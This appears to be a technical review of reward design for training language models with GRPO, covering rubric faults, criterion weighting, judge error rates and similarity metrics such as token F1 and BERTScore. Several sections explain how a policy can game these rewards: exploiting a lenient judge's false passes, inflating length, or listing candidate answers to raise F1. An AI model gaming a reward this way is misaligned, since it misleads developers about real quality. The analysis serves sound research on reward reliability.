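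| Rigid | The rubric insists on one software library when several would do |
| Redundant criteria | Separate points for clear writing, clarity of prose and being easy to understand |
| Hackable | Points for ten pros and ten cons, with no check for relevance or repetition |
| Misaligned | Points for academic citations in a haiku |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Five points for a memo's filename and one for its recommendation |

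These categories help explain why absence criteria are rare. A requirement that all facts be true counts as ungrounded verification unless the rubric also states which claims to check, which sources to check them against, and how many errors to allow. Because that is a lot to specify for one criterion, the writer must choose between a vague check for errors and a precise check that a particular fact appears.

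To test whether such faults can be detected by measurement, Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged 60 human-written rubrics for professional and command-line tasks. They made 720 versions, each with one kind of fault in a quarter, half or three quarters of its criteria, and computed 17 measures of each rubric, such as how relevant its criteria are to the task. In the versions with half the criteria damaged, a simple classifier identified the fault from changes in these measures 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same rubrics, was right 56.7% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound and did not identify the fault in any of the 60 rubrics with ungrounded verification.

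The comparison favours the classifier, which receives the differences between each damaged rubric and its clean original. Opus sees only the rubric itself, as a developer would. This advantage matters most for missing criteria. When half of a rubric is deleted, the remaining criteria still look sound, and the clearest sign of damage is that there are fewer of them, which can't be seen without the original.

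Merging rubric criteria into vague bundles raised their average relevance rating, because each bundle relates to more of the task. When a language model grades rubrics automatically, a rubric generator rewarded for relevance could therefore learn to write worse criteria.

### Do the weights match importance?

Good criteria can still have bad weights. Aich and colleagues test this with the content validity ratio, a measure from 1975 that psychologists use to check questionnaires. A panel of $N$ raters votes on whether each criterion is essential. If $n_i$ of them vote yes for criterion $i$, then

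$$\mathrm{CVR}_i=\frac{n_i-N/2}{N/2}$$

Four votes out of five give 0.6, and no votes give −1. The paper then uses three measures of calibration:

- Ordering calibration is the rank correlation between the sizes of the weights and the panel's ratios. It is 1 if the weights put the criteria in the panel's order and negative if they tend to reverse it.
- Core weight share is the proportion of total weight on criteria that most of the panel calls essential.
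- Failure score retention is the highest score a response can keep after failing one of those core criteria and meeting every other criterion. With positive weights, it is 1 minus the smallest core criterion's share of the total weight.

Across the 60 rubrics, core criteria had 83.5% of the weight on average, and retention averaged 0.950. The ordering correlation averaged only +0.195 over the 48 rubrics for which the researchers could compute it, and it was negative for 10 of those.

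According to the paper, an expert panel judged that those ten rubrics weight their criteria "backwards", but the experts are five personas generated by GPT-5.5. The correlation is also noisy. The rubrics average about 15 criteria, and correlations between unrelated rankings of that length would have a standard deviation of about 0.27 by chance alone. The reported test statistic implies that the observed standard deviation was about 0.30. Some of the ten may therefore be ordinary rubrics on which a few votes went the other way. The low average correlation is better evidence that people's weights and the model's opinions don't match closely, though it can't show which is right.

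High retention can result from a rubric's length alone, without any mistake in the weights. A response that misses one of fifteen equally weighted criteria keeps 0.93 of the score, so any long rubric deducts little when a response misses something essential.

*Not All Criteria Matter* tests criterion weights by whether they help a rubric pick the answer people prefer. In one illustration, where the question is the capital of France, equal weights let a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing beat a correct answer without them. In another, three overlapping criteria reward the same recommendation, so a one-sided answer beats one that discusses benefits and drawbacks.

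The paper's method has a language model compare two criteria at a time and choose the more important one, showing each pair in both orders. If the two choices agree, the method records a fixed ratio between the criteria's weights. If they disagree, it treats the weights as equal. The final weights are the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios. When the comparisons are consistent, these weights reproduce every ratio exactly. When the comparisons are too inconsistent, for example if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the model reconsiders them once. Ten criteria require 90 comparisons per round, and the 26 criteria in an average rubric from the presence audit would require 650.

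The researchers kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only the weights. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, with ties counted as half. The labels range from "essential" to "optional", like those Gunjal and colleagues use.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Numbers from a model | Labels from a model | Pairwise method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 79.5 |
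| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.6 | 76.2 |
| Average | 73.0 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 75.7 |

Asking a model for numbers barely helps. Coarse labels achieve more than half of the pairwise method's gain with far fewer queries. Another method, which ignores importance and only discounts criteria whose verdicts are correlated, also achieves more than half of that gain, averaging 74.7. Some of the benefit credited to importance may therefore come from giving duplicate criteria less weight. The researchers also chose two of the pairwise method's settings separately for each benchmark, which may inflate its results.

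On two of the three benchmarks reported in most detail in the paper, the choice of judge affected accuracy more than the weights did. With equal weights, accuracy on RM-Bench's chat questions ranged from 66.8% to 74.0% across five judges, and on precise instructions it ranged from 64.7% to 73.4%. On the hard chat questions, accuracy differed by only 3.1 points across judges, while better weights raised it by up to 4.6 points. According to the paper, the model may lack the knowledge needed to identify which criterion is more important in specialised fields such as healthcare.

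### How often judges get a criterion right

To measure each judge's accuracy, Mahmoud and colleagues had an untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model answer 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. They then compared the judge's verdicts with the majority vote of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A false positive is a criterion that the judge marks as met and the panel marks as unmet, and a false negative is the reverse. Both are reported as shares of all verdicts, so in each field a judge's accuracy, false positives and false negatives add up to 100%.

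| Judge | Agreement: medicine / science | False positives: medicine / science | False negatives: medicine / science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% / 93.0% | 4.4% / 4.1% | 3.0% / 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% / 92.1% | 4.8% / 5.5% | 3.2% / 2.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% / 84.8% | 7.7% / 13.0% | 2.9% / 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% / 75.8% | 10.3% / 19.8% | 6.8% / 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% / 67.5% | 37.1% / 31.0% | 1.0% / 1.5% |

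Every judge in the table is more often too lenient than too strict. The agreement rates also overstate how good the weak judges are, because untrained responses fail most criteria. In the paper's medical evaluation, the panel found that the untrained model met about 29% of the rubric by weight. If the same proportion holds here, a judge that failed every criterion without reading the response would agree with the panel about 71% of the time, more often than Qwen3-30B-A3B does. GPT-4o-mini would pass about 33 of every 100 criteria, and ten of those passes, nearly a third, would be wrong. The share of wrong passes would be about a sixth for GPT-OSS-120B and over half for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

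When a policy trains on a judge's verdicts, false positives usually do more harm than false negatives. Suppose none of a group's 16 responses meets a criterion, but the judge passes two because they mention the general topic. If the responses score the same on everything else, those two get an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, so GRPO makes the vague mention more common. If all 16 meet the criterion and the judge wrongly fails two, those two get −2.65, but the fourteen responses that GRPO reinforces are correct. The policy may stop using a good phrasing that the judge doesn't recognise, which is usually a smaller loss. False negatives do more harm on hard criteria, where the judge may miss the only success in a group.

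Panel members agree with one another on 95–97% of verdicts, but agreement can't rule out shared mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore compared the models with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They report macro-F1, which averages separate accuracy scores for passes and failures so that a judge can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. Panel members scored from 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100, within the range the paper cites for agreement between human graders on HealthBench and PRBench, a benchmark of professional reasoning. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

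GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel, so the human labels give little reason to assume that the panel is right when the two disagree. The comparison supports using frontier models as graders in general, but its responses came from GPT-4 models and its prompts had different rubrics. It also covered only criteria with positive weights, so it provides no direct evidence about how well the panel detects faults listed as negative criteria.

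### Does a rubric help a weaker judge?

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a rubric helps judge models of different sizes recognise the better of two health answers. The better answers were HealthBench responses that clinicians had vetted. OpenAI's o3 was instructed to plan how to degrade each one, write the worse version and record every change. The suggested methods included adding outdated medical information, cutting safety warnings, removing dosage details, disorganising the text and making the tone less empathetic. After manual screening, the researchers kept 3,027 pairs in which the altered answer was clearly worse but still coherent and free of dangerous advice.

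Each judge rated both answers from 1 to 10, with and without the rubric, and was correct if it rated the better answer higher. The rubric improved accuracy for judges of every size, and small judges improved the most. Rubrics written without a reference answer also improved accuracy, but by less.

This is good evidence that a checklist can make up for some of a small judge's lack of knowledge, but the test probably overstates the benefit. Removing a warning or a dose from a good answer creates the kind of omission that a list of required contents detects. The rubric writer's reference was also likely the same clinician-vetted answer that the judge had to prefer, in which case the rubric described the winner in advance. Because the screening removed dangerous advice, the test can't show whether a rubric helps a judge notice it.

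The responses in these tests were not designed to fool the judge. The o3 model was writing worse answers, and the untrained Qwen model was answering questions. Training, however, rewards a policy for whatever the judge passes. Suppose a judge's only error is to accept one empty phrase as proof that a criterion is met, and the phrase appears in 1% of untrained responses that fail the criterion. The judge is 99% accurate on those responses. If training raises the phrase's frequency to 50%, the judge is wrong about half of the failing responses. A developer can detect this only by measuring accuracy again on the trained policy's responses.

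## BERTScore, F1 and ROUGE as rewards

A developer who distrusts small judges can instead score each response by its similarity to a reference answer. Reference-based metrics take little compute and always give the same response the same score. But they train the policy to produce text that resembles the reference, so the reward is misleading when a good answer differs from the reference or a bad answer resembles it.

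Papers use the name F1 for three different scores. All three are the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but one matches words, one matches word vectors and one matches facts extracted from the text.

### Overlap of words

Token F1 counts the words that a response shares with the reference. Let $o$ be that number, $c$ the length of the response and $m$ the length of the reference, with each reference word available for only one match. Then

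$$P=\frac{o}{c},\qquad R=\frac{o}{m},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2o}{c+m}$$

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) explains that ROUGE and BLEU are variations on this idea. ROUGE is a common metric for summaries and measures recall. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count shared words and two-word sequences, while ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. BLEU is the usual metric for machine translation and measures precision. It typically combines matches for sequences of one to four words and lowers the score of very short outputs.

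Suppose the reference answer is "the drug is not safe in pregnancy" and a policy writes the four responses below. The last column treats them as a GRPO group with token F1 as the reward.

| Response | Correct? | Token F1 | Recall | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the drug is not safe in pregnancy | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.87 |
| the drug is safe in pregnancy | no | 0.92 | 0.86 | +0.68 |
| the drug is not safe in pregnancy because it can harm the baby | yes | 0.70 | 1.00 | +0.11 |
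| pregnant women should avoid it | yes | 0 | 0 | −1.66 |

The false answer gets a much larger advantage than the correct answer that adds a reason. The correct paraphrase shares no words with the reference, so GRPO strongly discourages it. Recall scores the longer correct answer higher than the false one, but it never penalises extra words, so a policy trained on recall alone could increase its reward just by writing more.

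The other overlap metrics do no better here. ROUGE-L in its F1 form gives the same four scores as token F1. BLEU limited to two-word sequences gives the false answer 0.76 and the paraphrase 0. BLEU with sequences of up to four words and no smoothing gives both 0, because the missing "not" leaves the false answer without a four-word match.

Extra references correct the paraphrase's score but not the false answer's. If the developer adds "pregnant women should avoid it" as a second reference and keeps the higher score for each answer, the paraphrase scores 1, but the false answer still scores 0.92.

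Token F1 also affects how long an answer should be. Suppose the policy considers adding one more word, which has probability $q$ of matching the reference. The expected score becomes $2(o+q)/(c+m+1)$, which is higher than before whenever

$$q>\frac{o}{c+m}=\frac{F_1}{2}$$

A response with an F1 of 0.4 gains, on average, from adding any word with more than a 20% chance of matching the reference. This matters for question-answering systems and search agents, whose reference answers are often a few words long. If the reference is the single word "warfarin", the sentence "the answer is warfarin" scores 0.40 and the bare word scores 1. If the policy gives warfarin and heparin a 50% chance each, naming one of them scores 0.5 on average, while naming both scores 0.67 every time, though an exact-match reward would give that list 0. F1 therefore encourages short answers when the policy is confident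 and lists of candidates when it is uncertain.

### Similarity of word vectors

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A pretrained language model such as BERT turns each token into a vector that depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different vectors in sentences about money and rivers. The metric then compares the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

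For each reference token, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the response and records their similarity. The average over the reference is recall. The same search in the other direction, from the response to the reference, gives precision. With reference vectors $\mathbf{x}_i$ and response vectors $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$, all scaled to length 1,

$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j,\qquad P=\frac{1}{c}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j,\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

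An example in Zhang et al.'s BERTScore paper shows why BERTScore should help with paraphrases. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the correct paraphrase, "consumers prefer imported cars". Token F1 also ranks the paraphrase lower, at 0.25 against 0.44. BERTScore can match "imported" with "foreign" and "prefer" with "like".

Whether BERTScore helps with negation is less clear. In the false answer about the drug, every word has an almost identical partner in the reference, and only the reference's "not" lacks one. If the shared words have a similarity of 0.95 and the best match for "not" is 0.60 (both figures are invented), precision is 0.95, recall is 0.90 and F is 0.92, the same as token F1. The vectors depend on context, so "safe" after "not" should differ somewhat from "safe" alone, but the score is an average over all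 the words. In a reference of 185 words, one "not" has a weight of 1/185 in recall.

An optional weighting may make this worse. It multiplies each token's similarity by the token's inverse document frequency ($-\log$ of the share of reference sentences that contain it), so rare words count more. If "not" appears in half of the references and a drug's name in one in a thousand, the name gets about ten times the weight of "not".

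BERTScore also has a rescaled version. Raw scores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues pair a million random sentences, take the average score $b$ as a baseline, and report $(F-b)/(1-b)$. They intend this only to make the scores easier to read. When BERTScore is the whole reward, GRPO's normalisation cancels the rescaling. If a developer adds BERTScore to other rewards before normalising, however, rescaling multiplies differences in BERTScore by $1/(1-b)$, so a baseline of 0.5 would double its effective weight.

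The published evidence for BERTScore comes mainly from translation and image captioning. In the 2018 WMT translation data, its F1 form correlated with human judgements of whole systems at 0.988 or above for six of the seven languages translated into English, compared with 0.970 to 0.986 for BLEU. For the seventh, Turkish, the correlations were 0.499 for BERTScore and 0.657 for BLEU, but only five systems were compared. The BERTScore paper also reports that the metric was more robust than others on PAWS, a set of adversarial paraphrases.

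System-level correlations average out a metric's errors on individual answers. GRPO has to rank several responses from one model to the same prompt, and a metric can get many of these rankings wrong even if it orders translation systems correctly.

### Overlap of extracted facts

In the third kind of F1, a program or a model extracts facts or labels from the response and the reference, and the score measures how well the two sets agree. The rest of the text, which is most of it, doesn't affect the score. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version called Anchor F1, which extracts proper nouns and numbers. In the paper's example, the source contains Alice, Paris and 2024, and the generated text contains Alice and London. Only Alice appears in both, so the score is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2), or 0.4.

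Radiology has more elaborate versions. RadGraph F1 compares the clinical entities and relations that a model extracts from two reports, and CheXbert F1 compares labels for a fixed list of findings. These scores can capture negation because present and absent findings get different labels. In the drug example, a label such as "unsafe in pregnancy" would separate the false answer from all three correct ones, whatever their wording. Anchor F1 would give no score because the reference has no names or numbers.

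The score then depends entirely on the extractor and its list of labels. If a report contains an invented finding that the labels don't cover, its CheXbert F1 stays the same.

### GRPO on four different rewards

The most direct evidence on these metrics as rewards comes from Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters with GRPO, each on a single reward:

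- ROUGE-L.
- BERTScore.
- GRM-LLaMA-3B, a learned reward model that reads the response without a reference. Its developers trained it on about 80,000 examples of human preferences.
- PrefBERT, the paper's own metric. It is a small model of 150 million parameters that reads the reference and the response together and predicts a quality rating. The researchers trained it on 19,000 answers with ratings from 1 to 5.

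The prompts came from three datasets. ELI5 contains questions and answers from a Reddit forum, Alpaca contains instructions answered by an older OpenAI model, and LongForm pairs existing documents with instructions that a language model wrote to fit them. GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5. Four authors also rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model wrote each answer. In the table, "good" means a rating of at least 4, and the last row shows ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers.

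| 3B model | GPT-4: mean / good | Humans: mean / good | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.59 / 53.2% | 3.21 / 37.8% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 / 40.7% | 3.31 / 41.7% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 / 47.9% | 3.23 / 41.5% | 180 |
| GRM-LLaMA-3B | 3.99 / 71.6% | 2.55 / 31.7% | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 / 70.7% | 3.36 / 51.0% | 258 |
| Supervised | 2.59 / 14.1% | 1.93 / 13.4% | 146 |

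In GPT-4's evaluations, using either similarity metric as the reward lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's performance, and lowered the smaller model's far more. The smaller model's share of good answers fell from 38.9% to 8.8% with ROUGE-L and to 6.5% with BERTScore, but rose to 65.4% with PrefBERT.

Human raters, unlike GPT-4, placed both metrics slightly above the untrained model. Li and colleagues overlook this reversal when they describe the human and GPT-4 rankings as closely aligned apart from GRM-LLaMA-3B. But with 150 prompts, a rate near 40% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the human results are best read as showing no clear change. People didn't rate the 1.5-billion-parameter models, where the judge found the most damage.

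The human ratings reported for the PrefBERT-trained model contain an error, because its overall mean of 3.36 is lower than its mean on each of the three datasets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5). The error probably doesn't affect its ranking above the other 3-billion-parameter models, since it leads them on each dataset separately. PrefBERT's developers rated the answers themselves, but they did not know which model had written each one.

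GRM-LLaMA-3B shows why the human check was needed. By step 60, the policy trained with it was writing answers as long as the 1,024-token limit allowed. GPT-4 gave that policy the highest mean score of the 3-billion-parameter models, but people ranked it second to last. PrefBERT avoided this problem, but training with it raised the share of answers that used structured formatting from 29% to 81%. Raters often found such answers more readable, so the change may be a real improvement, or it may partly reflect a bias in PrefBERT's scoring.

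The similarity metrics kept answers short, at 180 and 182 words. This is close to the length F1 rewards, since responses in the three datasets average 185 words. The policies learned little else. When asked to categorise several AI technologies, they tended to define each one in general terms instead. The share of two-word sequences that were repeats also rose from 4.7% to 8.6% under the ROUGE-L policy.

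During training, the ROUGE-L score rose by only 0.05 and BERTScore by 0.25. The paper suggests that the signal was too weak, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO magnifies even tiny differences in reward. A more likely problem is that the policy can't predict the reference's wording from the prompt. Differences in how much its responses overlap with the reference are then mostly due to chance, and GRPO amplifies them.

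Poor references add to this. Supervised fine-tuning shows roughly how good the references are, since it teaches the model to imitate them. These are the shares of good answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter models, according to GPT-4:

| Dataset | Before | Supervised | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | 49.2% | 2.6% | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| Alpaca | 47.4% | 37.9% | 17.9% | 17.4% |
| LongForm | 10.3% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

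Before training, the model was about equally good on ELI5 and Alpaca. Training it to imitate Reddit answers on ELI5 produced almost no responses that GPT-4 rated favorably, and the similarity rewards did nearly as much harm. Imitation did little harm on Alpaca, and the similarity rewards did less harm there than on ELI5, though still more than imitation.

### When content and similarity move apart

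Zhao and colleagues compare BERTScore with rewards for content. Their model, called an inverter, tries to reconstruct a short text from a single internal vector of a language model that has just read it. Because the source text is the only right answer, similarity to the reference should work better here than in open-ended writing.

To score a reconstruction's content, a second model answers questions about the source using only the reconstruction, and a judge compares those answers with the source. "Gist" questions ask for the main point, and "detail" questions ask for something specific. The researchers trained the inverter with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better response in a pair more likely relative to the worse one. For each text, they sampled eight reconstructions and paired one of the highest-scoring with one of the lowest-scoring under the chosen reward.

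| Training reward | BERTScore F1 | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist questions | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail questions | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on BERTScore lowered the two content scores by 0.007 and 0.003, while training on content raised them substantially even though BERTScore fell. This is good evidence that BERTScore is a poor measure of what these reconstructions preserve. It is weaker evidence that maximising BERTScore does harm, because the drops in content scores were tiny and training on BERTScore never raised BERTScore itself.

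Qwen3-32B gave both the content rewards and the test scores, so some of the gain could reflect its biases as a grader. Its grades correlate at 0.88 with those of GPT-4.1-mini, so the gain is unlikely to be entirely an artefact. Length may explain part of the fall in BERTScore, because extra words tend to lower precision. In runs that rewarded a mixture of gist, detail and Anchor F1, reconstructions by a model of the same size grew from 29 to 41 words after one round of training.

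Training on anchor F1 alone worked no better. Anchor F1 rose from 0.232 to 0.242, while the gist and detail scores barely changed. Zhao and colleagues keep anchor F1 as 30% of their final reward because training on the content rewards alone made the inverter less accurate about names and numbers.

Even the mixed reward didn't protect details on unfamiliar text. After four rounds with it, an 8-billion-parameter inverter's score for recovering the main complaint in summaries of patient notes rose from 0.38 to 0.51. But its accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, no better than guessing without any text, and its accuracy on age fell from 49% to 27%. Anchor F1 ignores sex because it is neither a name nor a number, but accuracy on age fell even though age is a number.

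### Similarity between radiology reports

Radiology reports suit similarity rewards better than Reddit answers do because experts write them, the vocabulary is narrow, and the same findings recur. In *SDR* (2026), Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues reward a generated chest X-ray report for being close to the radiologist's. They split both reports into sentences and turn each sentence into a vector, so the order of the findings makes no difference.

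They compare the two sets of vectors using the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances. The Chamfer distance works much like BERTScore with sentences in place of words. It finds the nearest reference sentence for each generated one and the nearest generated sentence for each reference one, then averages the distances. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of those distances. Suppose a generated report reproduces three of four reference sentences at a distance of 0.05 each and omits the fourth, whose nearest match is 0.40 away. The Chamfer reward is 0.91 and the Hausdorff reward is 0.60, so the omission lowers the Hausdorff reward far more.

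The researchers fine-tuned three vision-language models on radiologists' reports, then trained them further with GRPO. The table gives averages over the three models for the findings section. "Format only" is GRPO with a reward only for using the right template. Its scores were close to those of the fine-tuned models before GRPO.

| Dataset and metric | Format only | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|
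| ReXGradient, BERTScore F1 | 0.332 | 0.353 | 0.335 |
| ReXGradient, RadGraph F1 | 0.239 | 0.254 | 0.247 |
| ReXGradient, CheXbert F1 | 0.692 | 0.718 | 0.699 |
| MIMIC-CXR, BERTScore F1 | 0.316 | 0.333 | 0.336 |
| MIMIC-CXR, RadGraph F1 | 0.203 | 0.218 | 0.219 |
| MIMIC-CXR, CheXbert F1 | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.515 |

BERTScore should rise here, since it and the reward both use vectors to compare the generated report with the same reference report. The two clinical scores are better evidence, and on average they mostly rose too, though modestly. A reward for exact matches lowered all three scores on MIMIC-CXR, with RadGraph F1 falling to 0.172. Radiologists can word the same finding in several ways, so rewarding only identical text gives the model too little to learn from.

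On ReXGradient, the Chamfer reward improved the smallest model's similarity score but worsened its clinical content score relative to the format reward. BERTScore rose from 0.342 to 0.367, while RadGraph F1 fell from 0.251 to 0.224. This drop is not visible in the averages. The paper states that Chamfer was best for every model and metric on this dataset, but its results contradict that.

Chamfer training may also have made a model's reports less varied. Gulluk and colleagues sampled several reports for each image and kept the one most similar to real reports in the training data. This raised BERTScore by 6% to 9% for versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on other rewards, but by 0.0% for the Chamfer version. The simplest explanation is that the Chamfer version's samples were nearly identical, so choosing among them made little difference.

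Schmidt and Hofmann (2020), in *BERT as a Teacher*, faced a similar risk when they used BERT vectors to reward a model that generated sentences without a prompt. They needed a bonus for variety to stop the model from repeating a single high-scoring sentence. With that bonus, their reward trained the model more effectively than rewards based on shared word sequences. But they compared each output with a collection of sentences, so many different outputs could score well. This isn't true when each prompt has one reference.

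### When overlap is good enough

Summarisation researchers met these problems before GRPO existed. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a summariser directly on ROUGE-L. It scored higher on ROUGE than their other versions, but people found its summaries the least readable. Also training it to predict the next word of the reference summary corrected this. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used ROUGE to choose the best of many sampled summaries. Quality peaked with fewer samples, and at a lower level, than when they used a learned reward model to choose.

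Despite those results, training on overlap can work. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO with BLEU as the reward on general instruction-following prompts, and the resulting models were competitive with models trained with a learned reward model. Human raters also judged the outputs of both to be of similar quality. BLEU is cruder than BERTScore, so its success is hard to reconcile with the PrefBERT study if the metric alone decides the outcome.

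The references probably explain much of the difference. *BLEUBERI* used high-quality reference answers, including some written by strong language models. Such references tend to cover the right points in a conventional order and style, so a response that shares more of their wording is often better in other ways. Sharing more wording with a casual Reddit answer may not make a response better. Even with good references, a BLEU-trained policy is unlikely to surpass them, because the reward falls when its wording departs from theirs.

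The other case that suits these metrics is short answers with little room for paraphrase. When the reference is a name, a date or a dose, nearly every correct response contains the same few words, and most wrong ones don't. The main remaining check is whether the policy can raise its reward by listing several candidates. A sentence containing "not" falls outside this case, even if it is only seven words long.

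### A similarity score among other rewards

Developers can also use a similarity metric as one part of a larger reward. In *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) train a 7-billion-parameter model to watch a film clip and speak as one of the characters. The model describes the scene, reasons about it and then gives its line. Four rewards measure whether the format is correct, how similar the spoken line is to the reference line (using BERTScore F1), how well the description matches the video, and how much the description and reasoning help a frozen copy of the model predict the reference line.

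A character could say many things in a given scene, so BERTScore, which measures the similarity between two lines of dialogue, would be an unreliable reward on its own. The other terms reward noticing and using what is in the clip, which BERTScore hardly measures. The researchers normalise each reward separately, so BERTScore's narrow range doesn't reduce its influence.

Before GRPO, the model averaged 69.79 on a judge's ratings of visual grounding, fit with the character and natural speech. GRPO raised the average to 73.13 with weights of 1.0 for format, 1.0 for BERTScore and 0.8 for each of the other two rewards. It raised the average to only 70.26 when the BERTScore weight was 1.2 and the other three were 1.0. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the higher BERTScore weight, which they say pulled the model towards superficial similarity.

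The weights don't support this very well. BERTScore counted 1.25 times as much as each of the two rewards for seeing and reasoning in the better run, and 1.2 times as much in the worse run. Its share of the total weight was almost the same, 28% and 29%. The main results come from one training run, so chance could account for some of the gap. No run leaves BERTScore out, so the study can't show whether it helps at all.

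Adding a reliable correctness check to token F1, with both rewards normalised and equally weighted, would only partly fix the pregnancy example. The three correct answers each gain 0.58 and the false one loses 1.73. The false answer's total drops from +0.68 to −1.05, as it should, but the correct paraphrase only rises from −1.66 to −1.09, so GRPO still discourages it slightly more than the false answer. The paraphrase's total doesn't become positive until the check has nearly three times the weight of token F1.

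## Training comparisons between rubric rewards and other rewards

A judge can also use a reference answer, either by rating each response against it or by applying a rubric that a model has written from it. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same model with each of these rewards and with a plain rating that used no reference, so their experiments come closest to isolating what a rubric adds.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. GPT-4o-mini judged 16 responses per prompt, and training ran for 300 steps.

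### Ratings, references and rubrics

In one set of runs, the researchers trained on part of HealthBench and tested on conversations they had held out.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
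| Rubric written with a reference | 35.9% |

All three rubric rewards here use implicit aggregation instead of the weighted sum of verdicts that most rubric methods use, so they differ from the plain rating mainly in what the judge reads.

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that reference into a rubric added another 4.2, so about two thirds of the gain over the plain rating required no rubric. The paper claims that even the weakest rubric reward "significantly" beats the rating against a reference, but the gap is only 0.3 points and the scores have no error margins.

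Gunjal and colleagues also compared rubrics that different models wrote without reference answers. Training with GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, compared with 31.9% for rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Qwen model was no bigger than the policy, but its rubrics worked about as well as a reference answer.

In the main medical experiment, the researchers trained on their own prompts and tested on all of HealthBench. The implicit rubric reward beat the plain rating by up to 31% in relative terms, and again beat the reference-based rating by a small margin. The model trained with the weighted sum also outscored the untrained model and Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, but did worse overall than the one trained with implicit aggregation. One possible reason is that a judge giving an overall rating can mark a response down for a fault that no criterion mentions, which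 a weighted sum can't do.

The generic rubric, which did poorly, also summed verdicts, so the fairest comparison is with the prompt-specific weighted sum, not the implicit version.

### The same judge in training and testing

The main objection to the study is that GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and graded the HealthBench answers. If the policy learned which phrasings GPT-4o-mini accepts too easily, its test score would rise along with its reward. The policy had many such errors to exploit, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that about a tenth of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts were false passes.

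The policy trained on plain ratings had the same judge, though, so it had a similar chance to learn the judge's habits. The rubric-trained policies did have some advantage, because HealthBench grades answers against criteria and only they had been trained that way. But if familiarity with the test's style explained much, the physicians' rubrics should have worked best, because physicians also wrote the test. Instead, training on them led to a score 1.1 points lower than training on the automatic rubrics.

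A second check is to change the training judge. Gunjal and colleagues did this on their synthetic medical data:

| Training judge | Implicit rubric | Plain rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 26.7% | 22.0% |

Assuming GPT-4o-mini also graded these runs, a rubric advantage that came only from using the same judge for training and grading should disappear in the last three rows. It nearly does in two of them but is largest in the other. With the rubric, the smallest Qwen judge also produced a better policy than the two larger ones, which suggests that differences of a point or two are mostly noise. I consider this table weak evidence either way.

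The multiple-choice results are better evidence because phrasing that GPT-4o-mini rates highly does little to raise the score. A program extracts the chosen option, and GPT-4o is used only when the program can't find one. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard graduate-level science questions, the implicit rubric reward beat the plain rating by up to 7% in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 35% to about 37.5%. The researchers averaged ten evaluations of each model with the options reordered, which makes each model's score more reliable but doesn't show how much a second training run would differ from the first.

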